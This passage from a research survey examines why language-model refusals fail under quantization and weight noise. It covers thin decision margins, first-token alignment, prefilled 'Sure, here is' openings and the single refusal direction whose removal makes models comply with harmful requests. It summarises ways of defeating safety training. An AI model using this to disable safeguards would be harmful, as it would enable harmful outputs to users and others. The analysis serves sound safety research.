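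Their results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct come closest to showing that safety training creates an asymmetry. Before the extra training, noise of σ = 2 raised the ASR from 30.7% to 39.0% by Llama Guard's labels. After it, the same noise raised the ASR from 9.3% to 25.2%, nearly twice as large a rise. The noise increased the loss on ordinary text by about the same amount before and after the training (1.07 and 1.08). The new refusals were therefore easier to disturb than the model's grasp of language, although the trained model was still safer under noise than the original. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with a smaller rise in ASR after training. And by HarmBench's classifier, noise barely changed the trained Qwen model's ASR, from 11.0% to 11.6%.

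## Whether refusal rests on thin margins, first tokens or one direction

The way a model arrives at a refusal may explain why refusal would fail before skill, which neither a small set of critical weights nor a sharp minimum clearly does. Refusal may be more likely than compliance by only a thin margin, it may be determined by the first few words of the response, or all refusals may depend on the same direction in the model's activations. Each explanation implies something about which refusals a perturbation will break.

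### When a decision flips

For a given harmful request, let m be the score the model gives to the token that begins a refusal, minus the score it gives to the token that begins an answer. The model refuses when this decision margin is positive. A weight perturbation δ changes the margin by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of m. The new margin is roughly m + g · δ, so the refusal becomes an answer when

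g · δ < −m

If m = 2 and g · d = −10 for some direction d, the refusal flips once α exceeds 0.2.

This first-order condition ignores curvature, so it is most reliable for small changes. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) gives an exact condition for the scores themselves: the model's top token loses its place only if some competitor gains on it by at least the original gap between them, so raising every score equally doesn't change the top token.

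How easily a decision flips depends on both its margin m and the length of its gradient g. If the noise on each weight has standard deviation σ, g · δ has standard deviation σ‖g‖, and the decision flips with probability Φ(−m/(σ‖g‖)). A refusal with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8 is therefore as fragile as a sum with a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of bias caused by quantization, uses the same formula to calculate how many bits a behaviour needs. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so a decision with half the margin or twice the gradient needs one more bit to be equally safe from flipping.

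### Which refusals flip

*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) applies this reasoning to refusal. It compares real 4-bit rounding error with isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, and examines the margin of the first token. As Kaya describes the results, the refusals that were lost were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as the condition predicts. But the noise formula predicted too few flips.

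The formula may fall short because it assumes the rounding error has no special relation to g. If a real error is twice as large along g as random noise of the same overall size, a decision with a margin of two noise units flips 16% of the time instead of 2%. Neglected curvature could also explain the shortfall. *The Vulnerability Window* found a similar problem in some language models used as judges, so it isn't specific to refusal.

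Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, describe quantization differently. According to Kaya's summary, they found across 16 models that it shrinks decision margins, rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, which suggests a rule of the form

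m′ = cm + b

with c between 0 and 1. Shrinkage alone flips nothing, because a positive margin multiplied by c is still positive. The flips come from the offset b. With c = 0.8 and b = −0.4, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 becomes an answer, and no answer becomes a refusal. With b = +0.4 the reverse happens. The 4-bit shifts that Kaya measured in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B went in opposite directions, so under this rule their offsets would need opposite signs. Shrinkage still matters because it leaves the surviving refusals closer to the boundary, where a little extra noise can flip them.

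### Whether refusal margins are thinner than task margins

Thin margins would make safety more fragile than capability only if refusals had smaller margins, relative to their gradients, than correct task answers. None of these studies compares this ratio, m/‖g‖, for refusals and task answers in the same model, so the evidence is indirect.

Task answers also flip where margins are thin. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), one 4-bit method switched 8% to 16% of MMLU answers between right and wrong, but only 3% to 6% of those on PIQA, an easier test. More recently, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reported that a 4-bit version of a model flipped the answers to only 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

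The same holds for arithmetic. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined GSM8K solutions from two diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. Quantization flipped 47% of the tokens with a margin below 0.1 in one model and 51% in the other. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied social bias in 50 quantized models and similarly found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

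Refusal margins seem to vary just as much with the prompt. *QuantiBias* treats refusal, unlike bias in open-ended text, as a wide-margin behaviour. That fits blunt requests like those in AdvBench, nearly all of which Llama 2 chat refuses. But many replies were close to the boundary once Kaya supplied a compliant opening. Thin margins therefore explain well which refusals break first. But hard exam questions have thin margins too, so thin margins don't explain well why refusal as a whole would break before capability.

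### The first words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has written "I can't" will probably decline, but one that has written "Sure, here is" will probably answer, because training did little to change what follows such an opening. Changing one early token could therefore decide the whole reply. Qi and colleagues concluded that protecting the early tokens during fine-tuning would make safety harder to circumvent.

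*SafeStart* (2026) offers fairly direct evidence for this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised blocks called experts. However, it perturbs the models by reducing the number of experts in use, rather than by noise or rounding. Under jailbreaks that tell the model not to refuse, 101 of the Qwen1.5 model's replies made what the paper calls a forward flip, presumably from refusing to complying. In 92 of them, the first token already differed from the original model's, whereas replies whose label stayed the same typically diverged only after 10 tokens. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 41 of 63 forward flips differed at the first token and 57 within the first eight.

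A difference at the first token doesn't prove that the first token was decisive, because the same damage might have changed the reply later anyway. When the jailbreak set the opening words, Qwen1.5's forward flips typically diverged after 29 tokens, so some replies depend on a later token.

If rounding acts on the first few tokens of a reply, supplying those tokens should remove its effect. Kaya tested this by starting every reply with "Sure, here is". In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect largely disappeared. Rounding lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 10.3 points without the fixed opening and by 1.3 points (interval −5.8 to 3.5) with it.

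In Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, rounding increased harmful replies after eight supplied tokens and also after two (+6.8 points), with a smaller increase when none were supplied. Rounding must have weakened something that acts after the opening, such as the model's tendency to break off and refuse. It may also have weakened the first-token decision, but this would be hard to detect because the original model almost never complied when it wrote its own opening.

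Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which appears to examine the builds behind Kadadekar's audit, tested whether uncertainty about the first token predicts the loss of refusals. It found almost no correlation (r = 0.08, p = 0.81). AWQ made the first token less certain and GPTQ made it more certain, yet both produced builds that lost refusals while keeping their quality. The p-value implies a sample of about 11 builds, in which only a correlation above about 0.6 would be significant. Uncertainty about the first token is also a poor measure of the margin, because a model that is equally likely to begin with "I'm" or "Sorry" may be certain to refuse either way.

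Later work suggests the depth of safety training can vary. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard preference training and 9.0 after training in stages, so even standard training had some effect past the opening. The staged models were also more resistant when the start of an unsafe reply was supplied. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), models recognised harm more clearly the further they got into a harmful reply, but the signal was clear only when the experimenters inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. "Shallow" therefore describes safety training's effect on the text better than it describes what the model can recognise.

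Neither experiment perturbed the weights. If refusal is fragile because its training is shallow, the staged models should have wider safety basins than models trained in the standard way, and their arithmetic basins should not change as much.

### Early slips in arithmetic

An early error can also ruin an arithmetic solution. If a model writes that 17 × 6 is 92, every total that uses the result will be wrong. The model may later check the product and correct it, but a model whose safety training covers only the opening of a response is unlikely to switch to a refusal after writing "Sure, here is".

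Depending on a single token doesn't by itself make refusal more fragile than a long calculation, because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a refusal depends on one token with a 2% chance of flipping, and a calculation takes ten steps with a 2% chance of a slip at each. The model would have to correct about nine in ten of its slips to be as reliable at calculating as at refusing. A single decisive token is a weakness only if its margin is thin, or if the perturbation pushes the openings of many responses in the same direction.

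Rounding can also damage correction itself. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that 2-bit models often fall into repetitive loops, put off committing to an answer and use up their token budget. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) report drops of up to 69.81% in mathematical reasoning in their harder settings. The chance to correct a mistake evidently doesn't make arithmetic robust in general.

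### One direction for many refusals

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, located refusal in the activations. The method averages a model's activations over harmful instructions, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction r. Removing the part of every activation x that lies along r,

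x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, made chat models comply with harmful requests. Adding r to the activations made them refuse harmless ones.

A shared direction could explain why refusals fail together. A perturbation that lowers r̂ · x by about the same amount for every harmful request acts like the common shift in the invented example of decision margins. If the requests also start at similar values of r̂ · x, the perturbation produces a cliff.

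*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* argues that if one critical layer determines refusal, the margins of different requests are correlated and close together, so they collapse together. If many layers contribute, each margin is a sum of many parts, but that wouldn't necessarily make the loss of refusal more gradual. With ten equal and independent contributions, the average margin is ten times as large as with one, but the spread is only about three times as large, so the margins are more alike relative to their average. Abrupt losses do occur, at least when the KV cache is rounded. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* reports sharp transitions in refusal across 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights.

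A push that is the same on every prompt should also hurt a safety score more than a multiple-choice score, mostly because of how the tests are built. The right response to every AdvBench request is to refuse, so a push toward compliance can only lower the score. The right answers on MMLU are spread over four letters, so a push toward A makes the model miss some questions whose answer is B, C or D but get some right whose answer is A. A safety test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts would have a similar balance, because a push toward compliance would also remove some false refusals.

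If refusals share a direction, refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts should rise or fall together. In Kaya's tests they partly did, at least for jailbreak-style prompts. Qwen2.5-3B continued more harmful replies, and its refusal rate on XSTest's plainly worded safe requests fell by 6.4 points, though this drop wasn't significant after correction. But Llama-3.2-3B became more reluctant only on the jailbreak-style prompts, so the effect wasn't the same for every prompt.

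### A direction that survives rounding

Quantization barely changed the refusal direction in two models, which suggests that it doesn't break refusal by destroying that direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, recalculated the direction after compressing Llama 2 chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B. With LLM.int8() and AWQ, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 0.996 with the original. Pruning, which here set half the weights to zero, gave cosine similarities of 0.34 to 0.90. Removing the recalculated direction still disabled refusal in the compressed versions of both models.

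Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. But they report attack success rates only for the pruned models, and even among those, the cosine similarity between the original and altered directions predicts the rate poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 had cosines of 0.35 and 0.34, yet one answered 17% of harmful requests, about the same as the original's 16%, and the other answered 60%. Some of the low cosines may also come from how the directions were chosen. The method picks the layer and token position where the direction works best, and for most of the pruned models these differed from the original model's. The one pruned model where they were the same had the highest cosine, 0.90.

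They pruned each model twice, once using ordinary instructions as calibration text and once using harmful requests that Llama 2 had refused. In Llama 2, attacks that append an adversarial string to the request then succeeded 24% of the time with ordinary instructions and 13% with refused requests. In Llama 3, the rates were 13% and 4%. With 100 test prompts these gaps are only moderately reliable, and the calibration and test requests came from the same list. The results still suggest that a compression method preserves refusal better when its calibration text contains refusals.

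Quantized builds that have lost their refusals can also keep the refusal direction. Chimeraforge reports a cosine similarity above 0.97 between the original and quantized directions, in a set that includes builds that refuse far less often than the original. If a software mismatch caused some of those losses, we would expect the direction to stay intact. There is also a more basic reason the direction can survive when refusals don't.

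The refusal direction r is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. If rounding adds the same vector e to every activation, r doesn't change, but each activation's position along it moves by r̂ · e, which may be enough to carry it across the boundary between refusing and complying. A high cosine therefore rules out a rotated direction but not a shift in the activations along it. Kaya did find such shifts, although they predicted behaviour poorly.

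Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work from 2025 that found cones of directions able to control refusal, and a separate direction for recognising harm. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while it complies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) calculated directions for 11 types of refusal and found that they differ, though steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. It attributes this to a shared core combined with features specific to each category. An error that affects the core should weaken all refusals, while one that affects a category's own features might weaken only that category. Reporting refusal rates separately for each type of request would help distinguish these cases.

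Refusal's dependence on its first tokens and its dependence on one direction may have the same cause. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that training on refusals that all begin with the same word pushes the activations in only a few directions. It measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of a matrix's size. For a list of first words, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with the same word and 4 if four first words are equally common. The link from the training text to the refusal direction is partly a conjecture. If it is right, training on varied refusals should also make refusal drop less steeply under weight noise.

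The table compares the predictions of these explanations with the results.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | Weakly held refusals break first | Yes, in Razan and Shivam's first-token test |
| Thin margins | Refusals have thinner margins than task answers | Not measured in one model; both vary with the prompt |
| First tokens | Flipped replies differ from the start | Yes, in 92 of 101 and 41 of 63 flips in *SafeStart* |
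| First tokens | Supplying the opening removes the effect of rounding | Yes in Llama-3.2-3B, no in Qwen2.5-3B (Kaya) |
| One direction | Quantized models that stop refusing have a different direction | No, cosine above 0.97 (Chimeraforge) |
| One direction | Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts change together | Partly, mostly for prompts in jailbreak style (Kaya) |
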